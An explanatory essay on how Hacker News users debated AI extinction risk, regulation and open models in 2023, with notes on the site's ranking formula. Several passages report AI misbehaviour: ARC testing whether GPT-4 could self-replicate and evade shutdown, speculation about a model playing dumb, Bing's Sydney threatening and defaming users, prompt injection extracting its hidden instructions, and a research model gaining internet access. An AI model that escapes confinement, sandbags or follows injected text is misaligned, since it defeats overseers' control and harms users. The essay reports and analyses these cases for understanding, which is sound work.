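# Hacker News and the AI-risk debate of 2023

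## How Hacker News works and how much attention it gave AI in 2023

Hacker News is a website where people post links, mostly about software, science and startups, and argue about them in the comments. Y Combinator, an American firm that invests in startups, owns and funds the site. Paul Graham, one of the firm's founders, started it in 2007 and at first moderated it himself, when it had about 1,600 visitors a day. By about November 2022, the month OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the moderator who posts as dang (Daniel Gackle, according to Wikipedia's *Hacker News*) put the audience at around five million people a month. They submitted about 1,300 stories and wrote about 13,000 comments a day.

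Many of these readers write software for a living, and some work on AI. When the danger of advanced AI became a public question in 2023, they argued about it at length, so the site is a good record of what technical people said that year, though a poor guide to public opinion. The site's guidelines also shape the record. They say that a story belongs there if it "gratifies one's intellectual curiosity" and that most politics does not belong. Stories about AI policy can fit either description.

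### How a story reaches the front page

Users submit links, and other users vote them up. A story's points consist mainly of these upvotes. Users can't vote a story down, but they can flag it as unfit for the site. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the ranking software divides a story's points by a power of its age. The FAQ also lists other things that affect the ranking: flags, anti-abuse software, a demotion for "overheated discussions", weights on certain accounts or sites, and action by moderators. It says that moderators step in less when Y Combinator is the topic. This policy matters for 2023 because one of the year's biggest stories was about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a former president of Y Combinator.

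The formula itself is public, because an early version of the site's code is. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) sets it out, slightly simplified, as:

rank = (points − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Age has a larger exponent than votes, so every story eventually sinks, however many votes it gets. The penalty for heated discussion applies once a story has more than about 20 comments and more comments than points. The code then multiplies the rank by (points ÷ comments)², counting the story itself as a comment.

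The reasoning, as a user explained in *Tell HN*, is that the same few people keep answering each other in a quarrel, so comments pile up, but each person can upvote the story only once. The rule is crude and also catches discussions that aren't quarrels. The same user pointed to one about bathrooms in houses, which had over 200 comments and fewer than 100 upvotes.

Ken Shirriff checked the published code against the live site. For *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), he collected the top 60 stories every minute for several days and compared their positions with the formula. The formula mostly held, but the heated-discussion penalty began at 40 comments, and he suspected that the site cubed the ratio where the published code squared it. One story fell from fifth place to 22nd as soon as it reached 40 comments. On average, about 20% of front-page stories carried a penalty. Y Combinator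 may well have changed the numbers since, but dang later confirmed that a "flamewar detector" exists. He added that moderators review the stories it catches and switch it off for threads that are not flamewars.

Suppose two stories are both four hours old. Story A has 101 points and 50 comments, and story B has 201 points and 400 comments. The formula gives 100^0.8 ÷ 6^1.8, or about 1.58, for A and 200^0.8 ÷ 6^1.8, or about 2.76, for B. But B has more comments than points, so the code multiplies its result by (201 ÷ 401)², or roughly a quarter. This lowers B to 0.69, or to 0.35 if the code cubes the ratio, as Shirriff suspected. Either way, A ranks above B with about half the points.

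So a story's final points don't show how high it once ranked. B might finish the day with twice A's points without ever having ranked above it. Moderation adds to the uncertainty. In *How Hacker News stays interesting*, Fisher (2019) says his essay about his flat-earther parents was at the top for about an hour and then dropped to 26th. The moderators told him that one of them had penalized it, that the software for detecting overheated discussions had then been triggered, and that users had flagged it. An angry thread about AI could fall in the same way while its points kept rising.

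### The camps and the year's events

Three camps recur in the threads of 2023. People worried about extinction risk thought that advanced AI might kill all or nearly all humans. Sceptics doubted this, whether or not they worried about AI's other harms, such as fraud or lost jobs. Accelerationists wanted companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Most of the arguments started from one of these events:

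- 15 February: the programmer Simon Willison writes up the hostile replies of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney.
- 14 March: OpenAI releases its model GPT-4.
- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training stronger models.
- 29 March: *TIME* publishes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down large training runs.
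- 1 May: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announces that he has left Google and warns about AI.
- 4 May: a memo leaks in which a Google engineer argues that free, open models are catching up with Google's and OpenAI's.
- 16 May: Altman tells US senators that the government should license powerful models.
- 30 May: hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
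- 5 July: OpenAI announces Superalignment, a project to control AI systems smarter than people.
- 18 July: Meta releases Llama 2, a model that people can download and run themselves.
- 16 October: the investor Marc Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- 30 October: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November: governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety.
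- 17–22 November: OpenAI's board fires Altman and then agrees to take him back.
- 8 December: negotiators for the European Union agree on the AI Act.

### How much attention AI got

The first event on the list was already very large by the site's standards. Willison (2023) reports in *Analytics* that his Bing post stayed at the top of Hacker News for a full day and, two days after publication, was the 18th most popular post in the site's history.

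Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at the company Fractal, used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to analyse 24,910 stories that had reached Hacker News's top ten between January 2019 and mid-August 2025. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reports that he found 89 stories about AI in the last quarter of 2022 and 174 in the first quarter of 2023. His total works out at about ten stories a day. If that rate was steady, AI's share of these stories rose from about a tenth to nearly a fifth from one quarter to the next.

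The cause of the jump is less certain. FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, a short summary of the study, dates the take-off to GPT-4 rather than ChatGPT. But GPT-4 came out on 14 March, ten weeks into the thirteen-week quarter, so a good part of the doubling probably came before it. Perkel's latest count is also hard to believe. Gizmodo reports 337 AI stories for the first half of the third quarter of 2025, which at ten stories a day would be about seven in ten. Users discussing the study that August, in a thread preserved on frontpage, found lower shares, counting six AI stories among the thirty on the front page one weekend and thirteen on a day the week before.

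The surge of AI stories in early 2023 was large for its time, but Hacker News has clearly given AI far more attention since. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf looked at the top five stories of each day in February 2026 and found only three days without one about language models.

Votes give some idea of which AI stories people cared about. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* lists 71 links to OpenAI's own sites that earned at least 50 points in 2023. The table compares four of the most popular technical and product pages with nine about safety, governance or preparation for more powerful systems.

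| OpenAI page | Date on Hacker News | Points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March | 4,091 |
| ChatGPT Plugins | 23 March | 1,875 |
| Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs | 1 March | 1,423 |
| Language models can explain neurons in language models | 9 May | 688 |
| GPT-4 System Card | 17 March | 272 |
| Introducing Superalignment | 5 July | 219 |
| OpenAI Preparedness Challenge | 26 October | 154 |
| Weak-to-Strong Generalization | 14 December | 149 |
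| Planning for AGI and Beyond | 24 February | 122 |
| Governance of Superintelligence | 22 May | 93 |
| Our Approach to AI Safety | 5 April | 76 |
| Preparedness Framework | 24 December | 64 |
| Moving AI governance forward | 21 July | 54 |

The nine safety and governance pages, from the System Card down, earned 1,203 points in total, fewer than the one page announcing that programmers could build on ChatGPT. The System Card, which describes GPT-4's dangers and how OpenAI tested for them, got about a fifteenth as many points as the page on GPT-4 itself.

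The table does not support the conclusion that Hacker News users were indifferent to AI risk, because it covers only links to OpenAI's site. It leaves out the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and all the press coverage. Users may also have been interested in the subject but bored by a company's policy statements. The success of the page on neurons suggests this, since it describes an attempt to work out what goes on inside a language model, which most people would call safety research. The highest score in Plushcap's list, 5,710, went to the board's announcement that it had fired Altman, which is neither a product nor a safety paper.

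### The GPT-4 launch thread

People who wanted to discuss GPT-4's dangers could do so in the launch thread rather than in a separate story, and a few did. Hacker News ranks comments much as it ranks stories, so the order of comments in a saved copy gives a rough idea of what readers valued.

The first comment, by the user hooande, was about the longer context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. A window of 32,000 tokens, or about 25,000 words, would let a doctor paste in a patient's whole history or a lawyer an entire case, and hooande called the result a "Second Opinion machine". The replies were mostly practical. Several people objected that clients do not let professionals send their data to third parties, and others wanted a model they could run on their own hardware. One user cited Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" to argue that people come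 to rely on a tool that mostly works and then overlook the errors it fails to catch.

The second comment, by Imnimo, reported a test of GPT-4. In a well-known puzzle, a man must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, and the goat has to go first. Imnimo changed the rules so that the dangerous item was a lion, which could not be left with either the goat or the cabbage. GPT-4 still took the goat first, and gave the same plan again after Imnimo pointed out the mistake. A very long argument followed about whether the model was reasoning badly or only reciting. One side held that a language model only predicts likely text. The other side cited an experiment in which a small model, trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, had formed an internal picture of the board. When another user replaced the animals with letters, GPT-4 got the answer right but also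 mentioned a restriction that was not in the puzzle, so both sides could cite the result.

The third comment attacked OpenAI for publishing a long technical report that left out even the size of the model.

Only the fourth dealt with the kind of danger that worried the extinction camp. The user AJRF quoted a footnote about a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. ARC had let GPT-4 run code and delegate to copies of itself, and had investigated whether such a program, given a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to stop. AJRF called this "the scariest thing i've read about AI/ML to date". Most people who replied told jokes or recommended science fiction. PoignardAzur took it more seriously and asked whether a model might notice that it was being studied and "play dumb". PoignardAzur did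 not expect GPT-4 to do this, and thought OpenAI was "surprisingly prudent" to have run the test.

The subject came up on launch day, fairly high on the page, but most people there treated it as an idea for fiction.

### What the sentiment studies measured

Several people have used language models to score the mood of Hacker News. Only one of these studies, an analysis on the software company Anaconda's site, ends in 2023. It covers about 100,000 stories from January 2020 to June 2023, each with at least 20 upvotes and more than five comments. Meta's model Llama 3 generated ten topic tags for each story from the opening of the linked page. It then rated each discussion from 0 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), based on the first 3,000 tokens of the comment thread.

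Most threads scored positive, with a modest decline over the period. AI topics surged towards the end. Yet no AI topic appears among the 19 best-loved topics listed, which include Rust and astronomy, or the 19 most-hated, which include FTX and police misconduct. The scores need some caution because the model never gave a 5, and it gave a 1 to a thread that the authors thought mostly supportive. For a discussion as long as the one about the GPT-4 launch, 3,000 tokens cover only the first few exchanges.

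Perkel's figures for tone come from after 2023. Gizmodo reports that 27% of top AI stories were negative in the first quarter of 2025, 36% in the second and 42% in the third, though he stopped counting halfway through the third. FAUN.dev reports that 52% of the AI discussion over the whole period was positive. Users on the site disputed the "negative" label. Perkel had described one essay as "pretty negative", and the top commenter in the thread preserved on frontpage objected that the essay only asked readers whether they wanted the future that AI's promoters describe. Another user complained that even a polite question now counts as negative on Hacker News.

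Hacker News posts also tend to be negative in general. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach found that nearly 65% of a sample of posts were negative, regardless of subject. He and Perkel used different classifiers, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but 42% is not obviously high for this site.

The longest series comes from *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (easygenes, 2026), a half-joking April Fools' project. It used an AI judge to make more than 300,000 judgments of top posts and their top comments, going back to 2010, for "disgruntled AI pessimism". The score was at a record high in the spring of 2026. According to easygenes, it had doubled every year since ChatGPT came out and was on course to keep doing so. Despite the word "doom" in the title, the judge looked for grumbling about AI of any kind.

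None of these scores measures belief in extinction risk, because none of the classifiers was used to detect whether a writer thinks AI could kill everyone. Tone is an unreliable guide to belief. International students are on Anaconda's list of hated topics, although, according to Anaconda, commenters were angry on the students' behalf. In the GPT-4 thread, the user who was furious about the missing model size would score as negative, and so would those who called the model's reasoning smoke and mirrors. Yet someone who thinks the model is a fraud has, if anything, less reason to fear that its successors will cause human extinction. An accelerationist angry about a licensing law would also lower the score, while someone impressed by GPT-4 but privately terrified of GPT-6 might raise it.

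## The dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction

Hacker News users' beliefs about extinction are clearer from their arguments than from their tone. They had four specific public warnings to argue about, all issued between late March and the end of May 2023.

### The four warnings

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies refused. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as extinction. The more than 1,000 signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Goudarzi, 2023). One Hacker News commenter, discussing a signed call to restrict training, could think of only one good reason for it, which was that a language model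 might help someone make a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as HIV. The commenter found the other reasons much weaker and thought the restrictions would spread, because if strong models were too dangerous to publish, the software for training them would be too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, member countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later he added that he meant a conventional attack, which member countries should carry out even if the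 target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

The main Hacker News thread on his article drew 219 points and 404 comments, and a second drew 36 points and 79 comments. Because the main thread had far more comments than points, the published ranking formula would have cut its rank by about 70%, unless a moderator switched the penalty off. A 2025 resubmission drew only a handful of comments. One user wanted AI shut down for good, another called Yudkowsky "the best hype man for AI", and a third complained that he was not radical enough.

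Geoffrey Hinton's reputation gave his warning weight. He told reporters in May that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. According to TechPowerUp's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton Departs Google* (2023), he also said that at 75 it was time to retire, and denied that he had left Google to criticise it.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 people had signed it when it came out, including Hinton, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The statement reached the front page of Hacker News. In the comments on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, a reader reported that the first two comments in the Hacker News thread accused the AI companies of seeking regulatory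 capture. This was also the most common objection, though plenty of users disputed it, and the reader thought the discussion was surprisingly good.

### The case on each side

Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people. A superhuman system that didn't care about people would not need to hate them to kill them, because it would have other uses for the matter they are made of. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that if the first such system went wrong, nobody would survive to learn from it. He thought that solving the problem could easily take 30 years and that no company had a serious plan.

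A commenter in the November thread about Altman's firing gave a version of the extinction argument that relies less on Yudkowsky's certainty. Evolution selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception, so a process that optimizes for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. Humans also control most of the living world because they are the cleverest animals in it, and whether other species survive depends on what humans want. The commenter added that most "doomers" were afraid of what companies would build later, not of the language models of 2023.

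The sceptics had different objections. Some thought language models were a dead end, and others thought talk of extinction distracted people from harms they could already see. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. In December the user JZL003 drew a comparison with self-driving cars, saying that companies liked to discuss which pedestrian a perfect car should spare while real cars had trouble with traffic cones.

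A more original objection came up in a discussion of a short story by Gwern Branwen about a neural network that takes over the world. One user pointed out that companies are already superhuman. They have knowledge that no single person has, pursue narrow goals and can use their abilities to improve themselves, yet none has improved itself without limit. This is a good objection because companies, unlike superintelligent machines, can be observed. Its weakness, as another user pointed out, is that an organization can work on many problems at once but can't pool its members' minds to solve one extremely hard problem, a limit that a machine might not have.

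### Whether the faults of 2023 said anything about later models

Bing's chatbot, Sydney, was an early example for both sides. Willison (2023) took the title of *Bing* from the chatbot's reply to a user, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". In *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), he later described the chatbot as gaslighting and defaming people. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, expressed the worried interpretation that Microsoft had released a system that did not do what its makers intended.

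The obvious reply is that Sydney was imitating the angry conversations and science fiction in its training data. A commenter in one of the threads on Branwen's story accepted that such outputs were "just" imitation for the moment but was not reassured, writing that nobody could say at what point imitation would turn into real agency. The commenter was right about that uncertainty, but it doesn't make Sydney evidence of agency, and ChatGPT, which came from the same family of models, behaved quite differently. Sydney's behavior showed that a large company could release a chatbot without knowing how it would act, but it showed much less about the goals a more capable system would have.

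Bing was also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction. Five days before Willison's post, Ars Technica had reported that such an attack made the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The attack works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page it looks up as text, and nothing reliably marks which of them it should follow. Someone who controls a web page may therefore be able to influence a model that reads it. The damage depends on what the model can do. A chatbot might give a silly answer, while a program with access to someone's email could reveal private messages.

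Some people thought security faults like these were the risk that mattered. The security expert Bruce Schneier had signed the Statement on AI Risk, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he should learn not to sign group statements. He still feared catastrophe, because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same type. He expected some warning of new dangers, since clumsier and more annoying machines would arrive before any truly menacing ones. On Hacker News in December, not2b took a fairly similar view, arguing that a program with "no real intelligence" could do enormous damage if a careless or crooked designer told it to make money and avoid detection.

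Schneier and not2b think AI does not need aims of its own to be dangerous. Their view is easier to support than Yudkowsky's because people had already shown that the faults existed. But it leads most naturally to a forecast of fraud, sabotage and accidents, and the argument needs several more steps to reach human extinction.

Commenters disputed the limits of the 2023 models as much as their faults. In the November thread, a commenter who opposed regulation wrote that language models "might already be hitting a wall". Another called them a dead end, and a third said that AI researchers were still stuck on the problems of the early 1960s. The user wavemode made the most careful version of this argument in December, in the thread *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, submitted by vagabund. Wavemode argued that you can't predict the weather from a list of which days it rained, because you also need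 to know about the air currents and fronts that cause rain. Human writing is likewise only the output of human intelligence, so in wavemode's view a model trained on it will never equal that intelligence. The user og_kalu replied that models had learned to design working proteins from protein sequences alone, although nobody had taught them the chemistry. The user bayindirh went further than wavemode and said that an AI could only fill gaps within what humanity already knew.

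AI progress had not hit a wall in November 2023, or at least not a lasting one. By late 2026 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science. Bayindirh's limit was wrong, because this result overturned an assumption rather than filling a gap in what people knew.

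Wavemode had also said that children learn from the results of their own actions, not only from words. Another user, sdenton4, replied that if feedback was the main thing missing, general AI would come soon. Developers have since added a good deal of training with feedback, in which a model attempts a task and gets a reward for succeeding. So wavemode underestimated how capable language models would become, but may have been right that human text alone would not make them so.

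The progress since 2023 removes one reason for dismissing extinction risk, the expectation that the technology would stall. It provides little evidence about whether a very capable system would turn against people or whether developers could stop it.

### Whether anyone had described a mechanism

The sharpest exchange on this point was in the November thread, where a commenter said that fear of AI was a matter of taste until something happened. Another commenter asked whether the same wasn't true of nuclear war, which many experts thought possible and terrible but which hadn't happened either.

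A sceptic replied that the comparison showed what was wrong with "AI doomerism", because every step to a nuclear war was familiar. Countries had built the bombs and the missiles. The First World War had shown how a political crisis could escalate, and the Second had shown that bombing could level cities and kill tens of millions. Experts could calculate the result. For AI, the sceptic wrote, "There is no mechanistic model", and no expert had proposed a specific way for everyone to die. If somebody used AI to design a plague, other people could use AI to design a vaccine. The sceptic thought researchers should carry on, and policymakers should get involved once there was something solid to discuss.

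The commenter replied that if you play chess against Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation, you can't say how he will beat you, but you can be confident that he will, even if he starts a pawn down. The commenter added that a superintelligence would probably work through people by persuading them to do things that mostly looked harmless.

Yudkowsky had proposed a specific scenario in *TIME* in March, contrary to the sceptic's claim that nobody had. In it, an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build artificial life. The scenario still does not meet the sceptic's standard. Laboratories do accept such orders, but nobody had shown that an AI could design a new form of life and have it built by mail order, or that the result would kill everyone.

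However, a standard that requires proof of every step can rule out early warnings. The steps to nuclear war were proven technology in 2023 because countries had already taken them. In August 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible, nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction. Under this standard, Roosevelt would have ignored the letter. But physicists had split the uranium atom by then and could explain how a chain reaction might work, so Einstein's warning had a mechanism with a few identified gaps. The case that AI could cause human extinction had larger gaps in 2023, and people disagreed about where they were.

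The sceptic's calculation also doesn't show that nuclear war could cause extinction. Tens of millions of deaths would be horrific, but humanity survived the Second World War, which had a death toll on that scale. The case for extinction needs further steps, such as a collapse of farming under a darkened sky, and these are much less certain than the missiles, so nuclear extinction is also unproven by the sceptic's own standard.

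The chess analogy explains how someone can foresee a defeat without foreseeing the moves, but it assumes that the AI is playing against us. Carlsen's opponents know that he wants to win and have thousands of his games as evidence of his strength. In 2023 nobody had comparable evidence about a superintelligence. The commenter's argument about evolution and contraception was better because it at least gave a reason why an AI's goals might differ from ours.

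One step in Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI getting past its confinement, has since become less hypothetical. "Managing frontier AI risk" (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access, has its strongest models test the containment continually, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The incident is evidence against the view that developers can easily keep a model confined. It doesn't establish that the model wanted to escape, and the later steps in the scenario remain as uncertain as before.

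### Whether to trust the people giving the warnings

Users who couldn't settle the technical argument often debated whether to trust the people making it. In one exchange, a commenter said that earlier panics about technology had all proved false, and that this one was even less credible because those spreading it stood to gain money or power. Another replied that it should give people "at least some pause" when those who know a technology best make the strongest statements about its dangers.

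Critics of the pause letter charged that OpenAI's rivals wanted time to catch up. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis pointed out that the letter set its limit exactly at GPT-4, so a pause would halt OpenAI's progress while other companies, some of which employed signatories, improved their models. Musk made the charge easy to believe. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and by April the press was reporting that he had secured thousands of AI chips for it.

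The charge doesn't fit the Statement on AI Risk, which OpenAI's chief executive signed and Musk did not. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that nobody from Meta had signed either. Critics therefore accused the statement's signatories of the opposite motive, saying the leaders wanted to keep everyone else out. Each accusation may be true of some people, but neither explains why many academics signed, or why the environmentalist Bill McKibben did. McKibben told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier and hoped it might act in time on AI.

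Hinton's warning is the hardest to attribute to self-interest, since he gave up a job at Google before speaking out. But his expertise is in how neural networks learn, and whether a clever machine could defeat every government on Earth is also a question about politics, biology and war. Other experts disagreed with him, including Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, and Jeremy Howard, who builds and teaches AI. Expert warnings were a good reason to examine the argument that AI could cause extinction, but not a substitute for it.

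In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, disagreed with Yudkowsky but found his position consistent. Aaronson reasoned that if AI could become to us what we are to orangutans, a six-month pause is far too short, and people should stop until they completely understand the systems. The signatories of the pause letter were the ones who confused him.

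OpenAI's Superalignment team gave people a way to judge the company by its actions. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger worried about AI risk, welcomed this as a real commitment in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* but remained "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan.

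The December thread was about the team's first large experiment. The researchers had a weak model, at the level of GPT-2, supervise the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for humans supervising something smarter than themselves. GPT-4 performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, better than its supervisor but worse than it could have done. The user wg0 mocked the idea that this showed how to command a superintelligence. Akprasad noticed that the method assumes the weak supervisor has good aims, and oersted explained that the supervisor represents humans.

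The user logicchains thought OpenAI's plan to control an AI cleverer than humans was contradictory, because such an AI must be capable of critical thinking and could therefore decide that OpenAI's wishes were not in its interest. Veedrac objected that this goes from "control won't come for free" to "control is impossible" without any argument in between, and suggested that a person who blacked out whenever they began to plan a murder would not be noticeably worse at anything else. The user cwillu replied that logicchains' argument was not reassuring even if it worked, since if nobody can control such a machine, perhaps nobody should build one, a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's.

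Other users doubted OpenAI's sincerity. Righthand guessed that its use of the word "safe" was "99% PR". Esafak hoped the work would continue after the events of November. When daveguy asked whether the board members who cared about it had all gone, nuz replied that Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was "still around". Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into its planned four years. Righthand's figure was too high, since the team had done real research, but the doubt about OpenAI's commitment was justified.

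More recently, Dario Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay counts against the simplest charge of hype, that companies talk about danger only to make their products sound powerful. It also doesn't fit the pattern Spinellis described, because Anthropic is one of the leaders and was holding itself back.

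The sacrifice may be small, however. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'", estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. It also differs from the pause that the signatories of 2023 requested, which was to last six months, cover every laboratory and be open to outside checks. OpenAI stopped for eleven days and Anthropic has said it will hold off for at least six weeks, but nobody has yet tried to make all the laboratories stop at once.

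## The dispute over regulation, open models and acceleration

Most people who wanted government action on AI asked for milder measures than a halt, such as licensing the strongest models or requiring companies to test them and report the results. They thought a company should not be the only judge of whether its own product could cause a disaster. Many Hacker News users replied that large companies would shape the rules, small ones would be unable to afford to follow them, and nobody would dare to publish an open model. Accelerationists went further and argued that slowing AI down would itself do harm, because people would die waiting for the medicines and other benefits it could bring.

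### Altman's request for licences

Altman gave evidence to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, in *Transcript*). The central request in his written testimony, quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, was that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wanted an agency that could revoke licences. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, praised Altman as "night and day compared to other CEOs".

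On Hacker News that day, one user posted a letter for engineers to send to their senators. It said that the engineer's company could not have invested in AI if Altman's "roadblocks" had existed two years earlier. It also said that the law should leave research alone and regulate AI systems once they were ready for widespread use.

The letter overstated the proposal. Altman wanted licences only above a threshold, and a manufacturer's software from 2021 would almost certainly have been below it. But he had not said where the threshold would be, so the engineer could not be sure. Another commenter asked whether scikit-learn, a free library of fairly simple statistical tools, would count as AI.

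The best replies were about the word "widespread". One commenter imagined a small, unpublicized test of a program that makes realistic video. A tester uses it to make fake pornography of someone, and nobody believes the victim's denials because nobody knows that such good fakes exist. The commenter wrote that a restaurant has to meet hygiene rules on its first night, however few customers it has, and compared AI to medicines, which people can't test for themselves. Opponents answered that existing laws cover fraud and that Congress should protect jobs or power grids directly rather than regulate the software. Someone else suggested a one-page public registration with a contact, a description of the training data and the intended use. This was close to the "registration" half of Altman's request, a part that hardly anyone discussed.

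### Whether Altman was serving himself

A second, angrier letter in the same discussion called the testimony an attempt to "snuff out competition" from open-source AI. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* made the same charge at greater length. It argued that established companies often welcome rules because newcomers can't afford to comply with them.

If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends half a percent of its revenue on it, and a startup with $5 million in revenue spends all of its revenue. The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Altman said that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, though Fortune (2023) reports that he added, "We still need them to comply with things." Six days after the hearing, OpenAI wrote in "Governance of Superintelligence" that projects below a significant threshold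 should not need a licence.

One commenter thought that exempting startups below a threshold was part of the problem. A startup would grow until it reached the threshold, then have to raise a fortune for compliance or sell itself to a large company, which would end up owning its potential rivals. This is a good argument against a low threshold, but a weaker one against a threshold that only a handful of the most expensive models would reach, because a company that can train such a model is no longer small.

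Altman told the senators that he owned no shares in OpenAI. This rules out profit from shares as a motive, but he could still have wanted OpenAI to beat its competitors. In June 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act, so the company was less keen on regulation when a specific law was about to apply to it.

Two years later Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing that Fortune (2025) describes as focused on beating China. He warned against rules that would slow American companies down, and said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, called this the final form of a "pivot to jingoism". Altman's opposition to prior approval is hard to reconcile with his 2023 suggestion of a licence to release models.

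The reversal doesn't show why he suggested licences. Perhaps he wanted them while OpenAI was comfortably ahead and dropped the idea once they might slow it down. Perhaps he was sincere in 2023 and then changed his mind, or gave way to investors and a new president. He may simply have told both sets of senators what they wanted to hear. The timing also counts against the theory that he wanted a barrier against open models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, a free model close to OpenAI's best. OpenAI therefore had more to gain from such a barrier in 2025 than in 2023, yet he stopped asking for one.

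Hacker News users have continued to accuse OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture whatever it asks for. They did so when it sought protection from state laws in 2025, and again when it proposed mandatory evaluations of the strongest models. The accusation is not much help in judging a particular request, because users make it about all of them. Companies do try to influence the rules. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Debatable* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all moved into political spending. But whether a licensing law would be good depends largely on the threshold and who set it, whatever Altman's motives were.

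### The Google memo and Meta's models

The accusation was persuasive in May 2023 partly because of a document that had leaked 12 days before the hearing. Fortune (2023) names its author as the Google engineer Luke Sernau. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the document as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* but said they disagreed with it. In a passage that Willison highlighted, Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

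The $100 paid only for the last step. Meta had already trained the underlying model, LLaMA, at far greater expense, and outsiders adapted it with a technique called low-rank adaptation. A model consists largely of big tables of numbers. Instead of changing a table W, the technique leaves it alone and learns a correction, the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many, so one person with a rented graphics card can train them.

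Sernau had weak evidence that the results were nearly as good. His chart came from the makers of Vicuna, one of the adapted models, who had used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Later in May, Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style much better than its knowledge. Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats* also objected that most people won't leave a product they are used to unless the alternative is about ten times better.

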